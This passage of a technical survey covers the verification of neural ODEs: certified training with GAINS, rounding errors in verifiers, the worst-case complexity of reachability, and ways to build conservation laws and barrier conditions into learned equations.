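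If the starting levels went down to 0.3, δ would range from 0.23 to 0.86. The solver would double the step for the lowest levels and keep it for the others, so the analysis would have to follow both cases. Zeqiri and colleagues call this *trajectory splitting*. Loose bounds on δ can also cause it, since the analysis must include every choice it cannot rule out.

An ordinary solver also picks its first step from the input. GAINS instead starts every input with the same step, an average recorded during training. Its controlled solver takes at most about α times as many steps as an ordinary one, provided the ordinary solver never changes its step by more than a factor of α at once. In tests on images, models trained and run with the two kinds of solver did not differ significantly in accuracy.

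### Merging step sequences

With up to three choices at each step, ten steps can still produce 59,049 sequences. GAINS stores the sequences as a graph so that it doesn't have to follow each one separately. Each node contains the current time t, the length h of the next step, and bounds on the hidden state. If two sequences reach the same t and h, GAINS merges their bounds into one box that contains both.

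Suppose the integration runs to T = 1 with a first step of ½ and α = 2. From the node (0, ½), the analysis may find that δ could be above or below 1. The solver moves to (½, ½) if it accepts the step and to (0, ¼) if it rejects it. From (0, ¼), it may reach (¼, ¼) or (¼, ½), depending on whether it doubles the step. GAINS processes the node with the earliest time next, and the one with the longest step when times are equal, until every path has reached time 1.

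The solver's minimum step limits the number of nodes. The experiments used a minimum of 0.02, which allows at most 50 time points for each of about six step lengths, or roughly 300 nodes. As T grows, the number of solver steps to analyse grows at most as T² log² T, whereas the number of separate step sequences grows exponentially.

Box bounds alone are often too loose, so GAINS also works backwards through the layers, as CROWN does, to get upper and lower bounds that are linear in the input. A node with several possible successors gives several upper bounds on the same quantity, and GAINS needs one linear function that lies above them all. Finding the best such function means solving an optimisation problem with a condition for each of the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional input box.

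Zeqiri and colleagues instead rewrite the maximum of two bounds as a ReLU:

max(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁)

The method can then use the same upper bound for ReLU as star sets do. For example, let u₁ = z and u₂ = 1 − z, with z between 0 and 1. The difference y = u₂ − u₁ = 1 − 2z lies between −1 and 1, so the upper bound on ReLU(y) is (y + 1)/2 = 1 − z. Adding u₁ = z gives an upper bound of 1 on max(u₁, u₂), which is exact at z = 0 and z = 1 but 0.5 too high at z = 0.5.

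Certifying one image takes several hundred such merges in up to 512 dimensions. In tests on random bounds, the optimisation approach was more precise in up to 75 dimensions but took about 100,000 times as long. The ReLU rewriting removes the exponential dependence on dimension, so the total runtime falls from exponential in both d and T to order d + T² log² T.

### Certified training

A sound analysis can still fail to prove anything about a model trained in the usual way. *Certified training* therefore puts the bounds into the loss. At each training step, GAINS computes interval bounds on the outputs for a small box around each input and penalises the worst loss within those bounds. The box starts at almost zero size and grows during training. Analysing the whole graph at every training step would take too long, so GAINS samples up to eight sequences of solver steps from it. Because the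 loss covers only these samples, it is not a guarantee, and the verification after training uses the full graph.

The table gives 2023 results for MNIST classifiers, averaged over three runs and measured on the first 1,000 test images. Each pixel can change by up to ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. "Under attack" is accuracy under PGD with 200 steps, and "certified" is the share of images for which GAINS proves that the classifier gives the correct label after every allowed change.

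| Training | No attack | Under attack, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Under attack, ε = 0.2 | Certified, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial examples, ε = 0.11 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% | 59.4% | 0% |
| GAINS, ε = 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 21.4% | 0.2% |
| GAINS, ε = 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 84.5% | 79.7% |

The adversarially trained model resisted the attack on 95.4% of images at ε = 0.1, but GAINS could not certify any of them because its bounds were too loose to settle whether the model was robust. Certified training produces models that are easier to bound, but here it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by three to seven percentage points. For the final model, the attack found no error on 84.5% of images and GAINS certified 79.7% (last two columns), which leaves 4.8% undecided.

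These certificates cover much larger perturbations than those from tools that analyse the exact flow. An ε of 0.1 is 25.5 brightness levels, while the comparison of TNODEV with NNV 2.0 allowed changes of half a level. The GAINS model also has a nonlinear vector field and a hidden state of 512 coordinates. Most of the difference probably comes from training, because GAINS certifies nothing at ε = 0.1 for the model with standard training.

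The method does much worse on harder images. On CIFAR-10, Zeqiri and colleagues reported 60.8% accuracy and 57.1% certified accuracy, but the certification covers only perturbations of up to ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level.

They also tested forecasts for intensive-care patients from 48-hour records with up to 35 measured quantities. The model predicted the last measurement without seeing the preceding 24 hours. A forecast counted as robust if no allowed change to the inputs could raise its error above 1.1 times the original error plus 0.01. At ε = 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation for most measurements, GAINS certified 89.4% of forecasts as robust after certified training and none after standard training. Certified training raised the mean absolute error from 0.512 to 0.537.

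In later work, *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) uses certified training to produce controllers that provably keep trajectories inside a region. This guarantee concerns the equation rather than the solver's choice of steps.

### What the certificates cover

A GAINS certificate covers one input and a small box around it. Even if 86.8% of test images have certificates, each remaining or future image needs its own. An image rotated by a few degrees usually lies far outside the box, because many of its pixels change by more than ε. For the patient forecasts, the certificate bounds how much disturbed measurements can worsen the error, but an inaccurate forecast can still be certified as robust.

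Each certificate also applies to only one solver with one tolerance, first step and set of allowed step lengths. To test whether the steps matter, Zeqiri and colleagues attacked only the step sequence, ignoring the label, by pushing the error estimates of the first two steps across the nearest threshold. At ε = 0.1, the attack changed the sequence for 98.9% of images on standard models and 65.2% on models trained with GAINS at ε = 0.22. A proof that followed only the original image's steps would therefore have missed computations inside most of the boxes. The same concern applies to solving a whole batch with one sequence of steps.

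A certified model can in principle be a poor approximation of its own equation. If the controlled solver cannot meet its tolerance at the minimum step, it stops checking and accepts every remaining step. In the experiments, this happened only early in training. A poor approximation may not matter for classification, but it does for a model of a physical process.

### Rounding and mistakes in the verifier

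Computers round numbers, but most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 0.01 to 1,000,000 gives exactly 1,000,000, because the numbers the format can represent near that size are 0.0625 apart.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations exactly. It certifies an image if the top score leads every other score by more than the scores could change within the allowed distance. For ordinary networks, Murray's search found false certificates only for image changes with a total size between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. It found none among the certified test images at the standard sizes.

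Murray then altered the weights of an MNIST network by adding one million to each unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but they leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, he found another image within the certified distance that the network labelled differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

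The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features of their environment and then change their predictions. Every verifier they tested missed this behaviour. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would describe the theoretical network more accurately rather than the deployed one.

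The verifier's own code can also be wrong. Reachability tools for differential equations are complicated numerical programs, and Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, found errors in two implementations that could make them unsound. They instead let an untrusted tool compute the bounds and use a small separate program to check them. The tool proposes a polynomial in the starting value z and time t, plus an interval for the error. The checker substitutes this proposal into the equation, integrates, and confirms that the result stays within the proposed bounds. For dx/dt = x², with starting values from 1 to 1.25 and a time of ⅛, the proposal z + z²t ± 0.125 gives an error between −0.047 and 0.082, so it passes. The checker handles only polynomial vector fields, so it doesn't apply directly to networks with tanh or ReLU units. It also checks bounds only on the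 exact flow, not on the solver's output.

Rounding is harder to cover in a neural ODE than in an ordinary network. Murray also developed a certifier that accounts for rounding, but it covers only dense ReLU networks and not smooth activations such as tanh, whose computation also rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead treats the network as a program, usually in C, and verifies the code that runs. For a neural ODE, that code would include the solver and its decisions about steps. GAINS, as Zeqiri and colleagues describe it, does not account for rounding in those decisions. If its bounds put δ just below 1 for every input in a box, it rules out a rejected step, but rounding could raise the computed δ above 1 and make the solver take a sequence of steps that is not in the graph.

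## How hard verification is in the worst case

The verifiers described above can return "unknown" for a safe model, and splitting the inputs to avoid this can take exponentially many cells. Complexity theory, which studies how the time that any algorithm needs must grow with the length of the question, can show whether a better algorithm could avoid this weakness. The question here, called *reachability*, is whether a given model takes any input from a given set into a target region. If the region contains the unsafe outputs, the answer "no" verifies the model.

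Three levels of difficulty matter here:

- An *NP-complete* problem is one where a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one quickly, and such an algorithm would also solve every other problem with quickly checkable solutions.
- A *NEXP-complete* problem is among the hardest of those whose solutions a program can check in exponential time, and mathematicians have proved that no fast algorithm for it exists.
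- For an *undecidable* problem, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

### The step limit sets the difficulty

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, argue that even for a neural ODE with only five coordinates, computed by a fixed-step solver, the difficulty of reachability depends on how the question limits the number of steps. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is given in unary, where 1,000 takes 1,000 marks, and NEXP-complete if it is given in binary, where 1,000 takes ten digits. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable, even if the input set is a single point.

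How the number of steps is written matters because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. Twenty more binary digits allow about a million times as many steps, so even running the solver once can take time exponential in the input length. For a user who intends to run all the steps anyway, the relevant result is the one for step counts written in unary.

The unary problem is in NP because fixing which ReLU units are on and which are off at every step makes the whole computation a single linear map. Linear programming can then determine whether any input follows that pattern and reaches the target. The difficulty is the number of patterns. Four units over 100 steps have 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10¹²⁰, although a given network may use only a tiny share of them.

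It is therefore easier to prove that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. Every unsafe model has a short proof that it is unsafe, namely an input on which it fails. Proving safety means ruling out every pattern, and some safe models have no short proof of safety unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

### Storing a computer in four numbers

The proof builds a network that imitates a *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, and can carry out any algorithm. The construction works as follows:

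1. *Store the tape as one number.* Each 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1 and each 1 becomes the digit 3, in base 4. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64 or about 0.484.
2. *Read and remove the first symbol.* The formula 1 + 8 · max(0, x − 0.5) − 8 · max(0, x − 0.75) gives the first digit, here 1. Then 4x − 1 = 15/16, which is 0.33 in base 4, the rest of the tape. To put a digit a at the front, the network computes (x + a)/4.
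3. *Perform one machine step.* One coordinate holds the tape to the left of the machine's reading head. Another holds the machine's internal state, followed by the rest of the tape. A third is working space. A ReLU network with four units per layer reads a symbol, writes a new one and moves along the tape.
4. *Repeat.* Applying the same network again performs the next step, so the number of repetitions plays the role of time.
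5. *Flag invalid inputs.* A fourth coordinate starts at zero and rises if the network ever reads a digit other than 1 or 3. It can never fall again, and the target region requires it to be zero.

Ordinary binary digits would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, where 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, and the output of a ReLU network can't jump. With the base-4 digits 1 and 3, numbers that start with 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5 and numbers that start with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1, so the network can change its output gradually in the gap.

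The new part of the construction is the flag, which rules out inputs that are not valid tapes. Verifiers work with boxes of inputs, and almost no point in a box is a valid tape. Without the flag, the network might carry an invalid point such as 1/8, which is 0.02 in base 4, into the target for reasons unrelated to the machine. The flag raises the fourth coordinate to 1/2 at the first step, so the input can never count as a solution.

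A box of inputs now contains every possible tape, so some input reaches the target exactly when the machine accepts some tape. If the machine checks proposed solutions to a logic puzzle, deciding reachability is as hard as solving the puzzle. If there is no step limit, an algorithm for reachability could determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

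*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verifying an ordinary ReLU network with four units per layer is NP-complete even when its input is a single number between 0 and 1, so the problem can be hard without many input coordinates to split. The layers stretch a short interval until inputs that were very close together behave differently. With one unit per layer, the output either never falls or never rises as the input increases, and verification is fast, much as it is for the exact flow of a one-dimensional neural ODE.

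### From repeated networks to neural ODEs

Bournez and colleagues transfer the result to neural ODEs using a correspondence between leaky ReLU networks and splitting solvers, from *Vanilla Feedforward Neural Networks as a Discretization of Dynamic Systems* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2022). *Leaky ReLU* units multiply negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. A *splitting* solver divides the vector field into simple parts and applies them one after another. Bournez and colleagues add a fifth coordinate to convert the ReLU units into leaky ones. They then treat each layer as a splitting step of length 1, for a vector field that changes from one unit of time to the next.

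This argument requires every layer to have an invertible weight matrix, but the proof does not check that, and for many machines the condition cannot hold. As Duan and colleagues note, a leaky-ReLU network with invertible weights is a homeomorphism, so it never sends two inputs to the same output. But a machine that writes 0 over whatever it reads can turn two different tapes into the same tape.

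A simpler argument gives the same hardness. Let N be the four-coordinate network that performs one machine step, and let the vector field be f(x) = N(x) − x. One Euler step of length 1 gives x + f(x) = N(x), so Euler's method reproduces the machine exactly, with a time-independent field and no fifth coordinate. For any other fixed step length h, the field (N(x) − x)/h does the same.

In both versions, only the solver's steps imitate the machine. The exact flow of the same equation doesn't necessarily do so, and Bournez and colleagues leave open whether any Lipschitz, piecewise linear field has an exact flow that can imitate every Turing machine. Some polynomial fields and some fields with jumps do. The three levels of difficulty are therefore results about fixed-step solvers and don't directly apply to the exact flow that tools such as CORA bound.

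### What rounding and tolerance change

The construction needs exact arithmetic. A 32-bit number holds about 12 base-4 digits, and a 64-bit number about 26. Each removal of a symbol multiplies any error by 4, so a rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ grows to about 1 after 12 removals. On a real computer the problem is decidable in principle, because four 32-bit coordinates have at most 2¹²⁸ combined values and every run must eventually repeat itself. Rounding does not make verification easy in general, because older proofs of NP-hardness give each yes-or-no variable its own unit and don't need to pack many digits into one number.

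Allowing a tolerance on the final answer does not make verification much easier either. Bournez and colleagues consider a verifier that may give any answer when the closest output lies between δ and 2δ from the target. With six units per layer and a step limit written in unary, the problem is still NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and most other common activation functions.

*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) extends earlier work by Asarin and Bouajjani to show that reachability is decidable for robust systems. Blanc and Bournez let the state shift by up to ε after each step, and call a system robust if the points that stay reachable for every ε > 0 are exactly those reachable without any shifts. A system with undecidable reachability must therefore be sensitive to arbitrarily small disturbances. Informally, they regard undecidability as an artefact of a theory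 that assumes exactness.

Robust systems can still be very hard to verify. If the number of digits of precision that matter grows only polynomially with the size of the question, reachability is in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains all of NP. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) proves that some of these reachability problems are among the hardest in PSPACE. Blanc and Bournez also show that polynomial time is enough if, roughly speaking, only trajectories of polynomial length matter. Both results are for a single starting point, but a verifier has to cover a whole set of them.

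The definition of robustness also matters. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), Henzinger and Raskin showed that verification stays undecidable under a different definition. More encouragingly, *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives a method for *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. The method can prove every true reachability property in a robust class, even over unlimited time.

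### Computing one exact trajectory

An exact flow can be hard to compute even for a single input. In *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete*, Kawamura (2010) studied equations dx/dt = g(t, x) for t from 0 to 1, where g is Lipschitz and fast to compute. The task is to find x(t) to m binary digits.

Ko showed in 1983 that polynomial memory is enough to solve these equations. With Euler's method, each extra binary digit of precision roughly doubles the number of steps, so 50 digits need about 10¹⁵ steps, but the program stores only the current state. Kawamura proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for some g, so a fast method for all such equations would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. His proof stores a computation in the digits of x. This is difficult because the Lipschitz condition lets each digit influence only much lower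 digits. Kawamura showed that this weak influence is still enough to evaluate logical formulas built from "for all" and "there exists", which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Later papers examine whether stronger conditions on g make the task easier. *Computational Complexity of Smooth Differential Equations* (2013) covers smooth functions, and *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) covers linear equations.

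| Property of g | Difficulty of computing the solution to m digits |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz | Can be PSPACE-complete |
| Continuous first derivative | Can still be PSPACE-hard |
| Two or more continuous derivatives | Can be hard for the counting hierarchy, a family of problems inside PSPACE |
| Linear in x | Can be as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem |
| Analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point) | Polynomial time |

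A tanh network is analytic, so for a fixed network and time span, the time needed to compute the solution grows only polynomially with the number of digits of precision. A ReLU network is not analytic, but it has finitely many linear pieces, whereas Kawamura's g contains ever finer blocks, one for each possible question. His theorem therefore does not show that any particular neural ODE is hard to solve. It also concerns how computing time grows with the number of digits, and users of neural ODEs rarely need more than a few.

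### Whether this explains slow verifiers

Bournez and colleagues suggest that their result explains why verifiers slow down sharply as the integration time grows, calling the slowdown "an intrinsic complexity-theoretic phenomenon and not a solver artifact". Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously note that a worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

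The cautious version is better supported. The theorem shows that some weights make the problem hard, and the proof chooses those weights to imitate a computer, but it does not show that training produces such weights. The two papers cited for the slowdown also present verifiers for ordinary networks, which have no integration time.

Some of the slowdown comes from the tools. When the flow rotates a square of inputs, axis-aligned boxes around the square become looser as the integration time grows, but the problem itself is easy because a zonotope can represent the rotated square exactly.

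Several common properties of real models, including contraction, may make them easier to verify than the worst case. The machine construction is strongly expanding, since it multiplies a coordinate by 4 whenever it removes a symbol. If instead every solver step shrinks distances by 10% and the inputs are at most 1 apart, all trajectories lie within 0.001 of one another after 66 steps. From then on, a single simulation shows whether any of them reaches the target, unless it passes within 0.001 of the target's boundary. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability with a step limit is no longer NEXP-complete when expansion is banned, but they haven't proved it.

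Verification can be NP-hard even when the network is a contraction. If we multiply the outputs of a hard network by a tiny constant and scale the target by the same constant, the network becomes a contraction and the answer to the verification question stays the same. But the margin around the target shrinks too, so a user who needs only a fixed accuracy can ignore such cases.

A short time horizon can also make verification easier. The machine visits at most one new tape cell per step, so a run of ten steps depends on at most ten cells, and a program can try all 1,024 combinations of their values. A run of 100 steps could depend on 100 cells, with about 10³⁰ combinations. A short horizon only helps for models with few coordinates, because a wide network can hold each variable in its own coordinate and be hard to verify after a single step.

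Training can also move a model away from the hard cases. For example, certified training made Zeqiri and colleagues' MNIST classifiers much easier to verify.

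## Building constraints into the learned equation

A modeller can build a required property into the equation before training, so that it holds for any weights. One short proof then covers every model of that form, so no verifier has to search through inputs or activation patterns.

### Why a limit on the output is not a simple limit on the weights

An ordinary network can keep its output between 0 and 1, whatever its weights, by ending in a sigmoid. A neural ODE has no such last step, because its output collects the value of f along the whole path. If we add a small field g to f, the output changes by roughly

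∫₀ᵀ S(T, t) g(x(t), t) dt

where S(T, t) is the sensitivity of the final state to the state at time t. The flow shrinks or magnifies each contribution on its way to time T. Adding 0.1 to dx/dt = −x raises x(1) by 0.063, but adding 0.1 to dx/dt = 5x raises it by 2.95.

The safe range for a weight also depends on the input. Suppose dx/dt = −θx and x must be above 0.35 at time 1. If x(0) = 1, θ must be below about 1.05, but if x(0) = 0.9, θ must be below about 0.94. In a network, every weight affects the derivative at many states, so a change that corrects one trajectory moves others.

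Clipping the output after the solve does little to enforce a constraint, because it leaves the earlier part of the path unchanged and the clipped value no longer lies on the solution to the equation.

### Penalties and constructions

Adding a penalty to the loss only reduces the average constraint violation on the training inputs. Building the constraint into the equation means restricting the form of the learned function f so that every choice of weights satisfies it.

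*An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a simulated network of reactions among five chemicals. The reactions rearrange nitrogen and oxygen atoms but never create or destroy them, so the total for each element must stay constant. The table gives averages over 200 test trajectories.

| Model | Mean squared prediction error | Average drift in the element totals |
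|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻³ |
| With a penalty | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| With the rule built in | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The penalty cut the drift by a factor of about 60 but made the predictions about 12,000 times worse. It had a fixed weight of 10, and a smaller weight would probably have reduced accuracy less but allowed more drift.

An epidemic model shows how the construction works. The susceptible, infected and recovered shares S, I and R must always add up to 1. Let the network compute two numbers, a and b, and set

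dS/dt = −a, dI/dt = a − b, dR/dt = b

The three rates sum to zero for any a and b, so the total never changes. For the chemicals, a matrix M counts the atoms of each element in each chemical. The modeller finds a matrix B whose columns span all the changes that leave the atom counts unchanged, so that MB = 0. The modeller then sets dc/dt = B r(c, t), where c is the vector of concentrations and r is the network.

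This construction loses no flexibility if the rule is true, because every vector field that obeys the rule has this form. A Runge–Kutta solver also preserves the totals, apart from rounding error, because each step adds a weighted sum of rates to the state, and each of those rates leaves the totals unchanged.

### Shares and energies

The epidemic construction does not stop S from becoming negative. To prevent that, Yu and co-authors describe each share as the square of another number, xᵢ = uᵢ², and let the vector u move by

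du/dt = A(u) u

where the network supplies A, an antisymmetric matrix (entry ij is the negative of entry ji). For such a matrix, u · Au is always zero, so u changes direction but not length. The shares are squares, so they cannot be negative, and they add up to the squared length of u, which stays at 1.

This makes the model somewhat less flexible. The rate of change of a share is 2uᵢ · duᵢ/dt, which is zero whenever the share is zero. At the start of an epidemic nobody has recovered, but in the standard model R immediately rises at a nonzero rate, so the construction can only approximate that start.

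The solver also weakens the guarantee, because Runge–Kutta steps generally do not preserve the length of u exactly. In a test with five competing species, Yu and colleagues measured an average violation of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ for a plain neural ODE. This 11-fold improvement is much smaller than the one for the chemicals.

A similar method conserves energy. A network computes an energy H(x), and the modeller sets dx/dt = J∇H, where J is an antisymmetric matrix and ∇H is the gradient of H. The energy then changes at the rate ∇H · J∇H, which is zero for any antisymmetric J. For a system with friction, the modeller replaces J with J − LLᵀ, where L is any matrix, so the energy can only fall or stay the same.

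The model conserves the energy it has learned, which may differ from the real energy. Yu and co-authors trained such a model on a predator–prey system with a known conserved quantity, without giving the model its formula. Over ten times the training span, the average deviation from the quantity's true value was 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3.4 × 10⁻³ for a plain neural ODE. Over twice the training span, a model with a penalty based on the known formula had a smaller average deviation, 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the model that learned the quantity.

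The "compiler" in the title is a large language model. The user supplies an equation and a list of rules, and the language model writes a program in which only the unconstrained parts can learn. The mathematical guarantee applies only if the program implements the construction correctly. The generated code checks the rules on sample trajectories, but this doesn't prove that they hold on every trajectory.

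### Projecting the field onto a surface

Many rules take the form g(x) = 0. For example, a pendulum whose arm has length 1 has g(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, and its allowed positions form a circle. In general, the allowed states form a curved surface inside the space of all states.

White, Büttner and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Neural Differential Equations for Learning Constrained Dynamics*, remove the part of the learned velocity that points off this surface. With G as the Jacobian of g, the projected field is

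f − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹G f

At the point (1, 0) on the circle, G is (2, 0). If the network outputs the velocity (0.3, 1), the projection removes the outward part and leaves (0, 1). In general, g changes along a trajectory at the rate G times the projected field, which is Gf − GGᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹Gf = 0, so a trajectory that starts with g = 0 keeps g = 0.

A test of the projection method used a standard model of a power grid with 14 connection points. The state has 28 numbers, and 18 constraints fix the power that consumers draw. Over 10 seconds, the length of the training trajectories, the projected and plain models predicted the voltages about equally well. Over 500 seconds, the plain model drifted until it predicted that some consumers were generating power, while the projected model kept their power constant and settled almost exactly at the grid's true operating point. Projection increased the time per solve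 from 36 to 67 milliseconds.

Constraints can also make learning easier. The equations for a chain of eight pendulums are complicated when the state is described by angles. They are simpler when it is described by positions, but then nothing keeps the arms at a constant length. A model that learned in positions, with 16 constraints to preserve the arm lengths, predicted the motion better than a plain model that learned in angles.

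The projection handles only equations, so it cannot enforce a range such as a voltage limit. It also requires the constraints to be independent at every point of the surface, and the computation grows with the square of the number of constraints. More training data cannot correct a wrong constraint. If a pendulum slowly loses energy to friction, for example, a model projected onto constant energy can never reproduce that loss.

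### Pushing trajectories back

An earlier method leaves the learned field alone on the surface and adds a push towards the surface everywhere else. White, Kilbertus and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Neural Differential Equations for Learning Dynamics with Explicit Constraints*, use

dx/dt = f(x) − γ Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹ g(x)

where γ sets the strength of the push. On the surface g is zero and the extra term vanishes, so the model can still represent every motion that obeys the rule.

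Multiplying the equation by G gives the rate of change of the violation, dg/dt = Gf − γg. The theorem assumes that Gf is at most γ₀ times as large as g near the surface. The squared violation then falls whenever γ is greater than γ₀, so nearby trajectories approach the surface.

That assumption requires Gf to be zero on the surface, which means the learned field must point along the surface there. A trained network does this only approximately. If Gf is 0.1 and γ is 10, then dg/dt = 0.1 − 10g, and the violation settles at 0.01 instead of zero. A larger γ reduces the violation but makes the equation stiff. Euler's method, for example, needs steps shorter than 2/γ to keep the violation from growing. On the power grid, a solve took 75 milliseconds with γ = 0.1 and 245 milliseconds with γ = 10. As γ approaches infinity, stabilisation becomes projection.

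If a disturbance moves the state off the surface, the push brings it back, whereas projecting the field only keeps g at its new value.

### What a solver step does to the guarantee

Both proofs concern the exact flow, and a numerical solver can still violate the constraint. The rotating field from the wrapping example, dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁, already points along a circle, so projecting it onto that circle would not change it. But an Euler step of length h follows the tangent and ends outside the circle, at √(1 + h²) times the radius. After 100 steps of 0.1, the radius has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64.

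A better solver slows the drift. RK4 with the same 100 steps changes the radius by less than one part in a million. But it still does not guarantee a constant radius, and the errors add up over a long enough run.

*Semi-Explicit Neural DAEs* (Pal, Edelman and Rackauckas, 2025) corrects the state as well as the learned vector field. After each solver step, it replaces the new state with the nearest point on the constraint surface, found with Newton's method. For a solver of order p, a step of size h leaves the surface by a distance of order h^(p+1), so the corrections are small. For motion around the unit circle at unit speed, the correction just divides the state by its length. This keeps the radius at 1, but each Euler step of 0.1 turns the state by only 0.0997 radians, so after 100 steps it is 0.033 radians behind the exact solution.

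Their experiments show the same separation. One system was a body orbiting a fixed centre, constrained to keep its angular momentum constant. They trained the models on 6.4 units of time and ran them for 1,000.

| Model | Relative error of the state | Constraint error | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 3.54 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| With a penalty | 0.087 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.10 |
| Stabilised, γ = 2 | 0.157 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.43 |
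| Stabilised, γ = 10 | 0.474 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.68 |
| Corrected after every step | 0.197 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.21 |

The penalty-trained model predicted the orbit best, although it violated conservation of angular momentum far more than the corrected model did. Constant angular momentum does not determine the shape of an orbit or the body's position on it. The errors varied so much between test runs that the order of the last four models is uncertain. On two spring systems, however, the penalty-trained models diverged, while the corrected models ran to the end. On a robot arm that had to follow a given path, the corrected model's state error was 0.00002, compared with 0.037 for the penalty-trained model and 0.56 for the plain model.

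Pal and colleagues left energy-based networks out of the comparison. They cite a 2022 finding by Gruver and co-authors that most of these networks' advantage comes from assuming that the system has accelerations, as mechanical systems do, rather than from conserving energy.

### Barrier functions

Safety rules are often inequalities: a robot must stay on one side of a wall, or a concentration must stay above zero. The modeller defines the safe set as all states with h(x) ≥ 0 and wants *forward invariance*, meaning that a trajectory starting in the set never leaves it.

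A *barrier function* is an h for which the motion can always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h is large and the state may move towards the edge quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed, and at the edge it is zero. If α(h) = 2h, then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−2t), which never becomes negative.

Let the learned field be f = 1 and the safe set be x ≤ 1, with h = 1 − x. Since dh/dt = −f, the condition is f ≤ 2(1 − x). The smallest change that satisfies it gives the filtered field

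dx/dt = min(1, 2(1 − x))

From x = 0.4, the exact trajectory moves at speed 1 until it reaches x = 0.5 and then slows down. At time 1 it is at x = 0.917, and it never reaches x = 1.

One Euler step of length 1 from 0.4 uses the speed at the start, which is 1, and lands at 1.4. The next step uses 2(1 − 1.4) = −0.8 and lands at 0.6. The computed solution then alternates forever between 1.4, outside the safe set, and 0.6, inside it. With steps of at most 0.5, Euler's method stays inside, because a step of length s leaves at least a fraction 1 − 2s of the distance to the edge.

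Even a short step can violate a constraint with a curved boundary. If the state must stay inside a disc and is on its edge, an Euler step tangent to the edge ends outside the disc, as on the circle. The same step is safe if the state must stay outside the disc.

### A limit on the weights that changes with the state

*On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turns the barrier condition into a limit on the weights. With x fixed, the rate of change of h is a linear function of the output layer's weights, so the condition is a linear inequality in those weights. At each step of the solve, the method finds the weights closest to the trained ones that satisfy this inequality by solving a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. In the example above, a single output weight with the trained value 1 would drop to 0.4 at x = 0.8 and to 0.2 at x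 = 0.9. A fixed limit on the weights that did the same would slow the model everywhere.

Weights in the hidden layers affect f nonlinearly. For these, the method lets the weights follow a linear differential equation with its own control signal and differentiates h twice, which makes the condition linear in the control signal. The same idea works when the model limits an external input instead of its weights.

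They tested the method on a car that had to overtake another, using noisy measurements from a laser scanner. The table gives averages over 100 cases, and a negative margin means the car broke the safety rule.

| Controller | Trajectory error | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 0.46 | −17.3 |
| Separate safety filter with fixed settings | 0.96 | 24.6 |
| Separate safety filter with trained settings | 0.34 | 7.7 |
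| Barrier condition inside the neural ODE | 0.36 | 1.8 |

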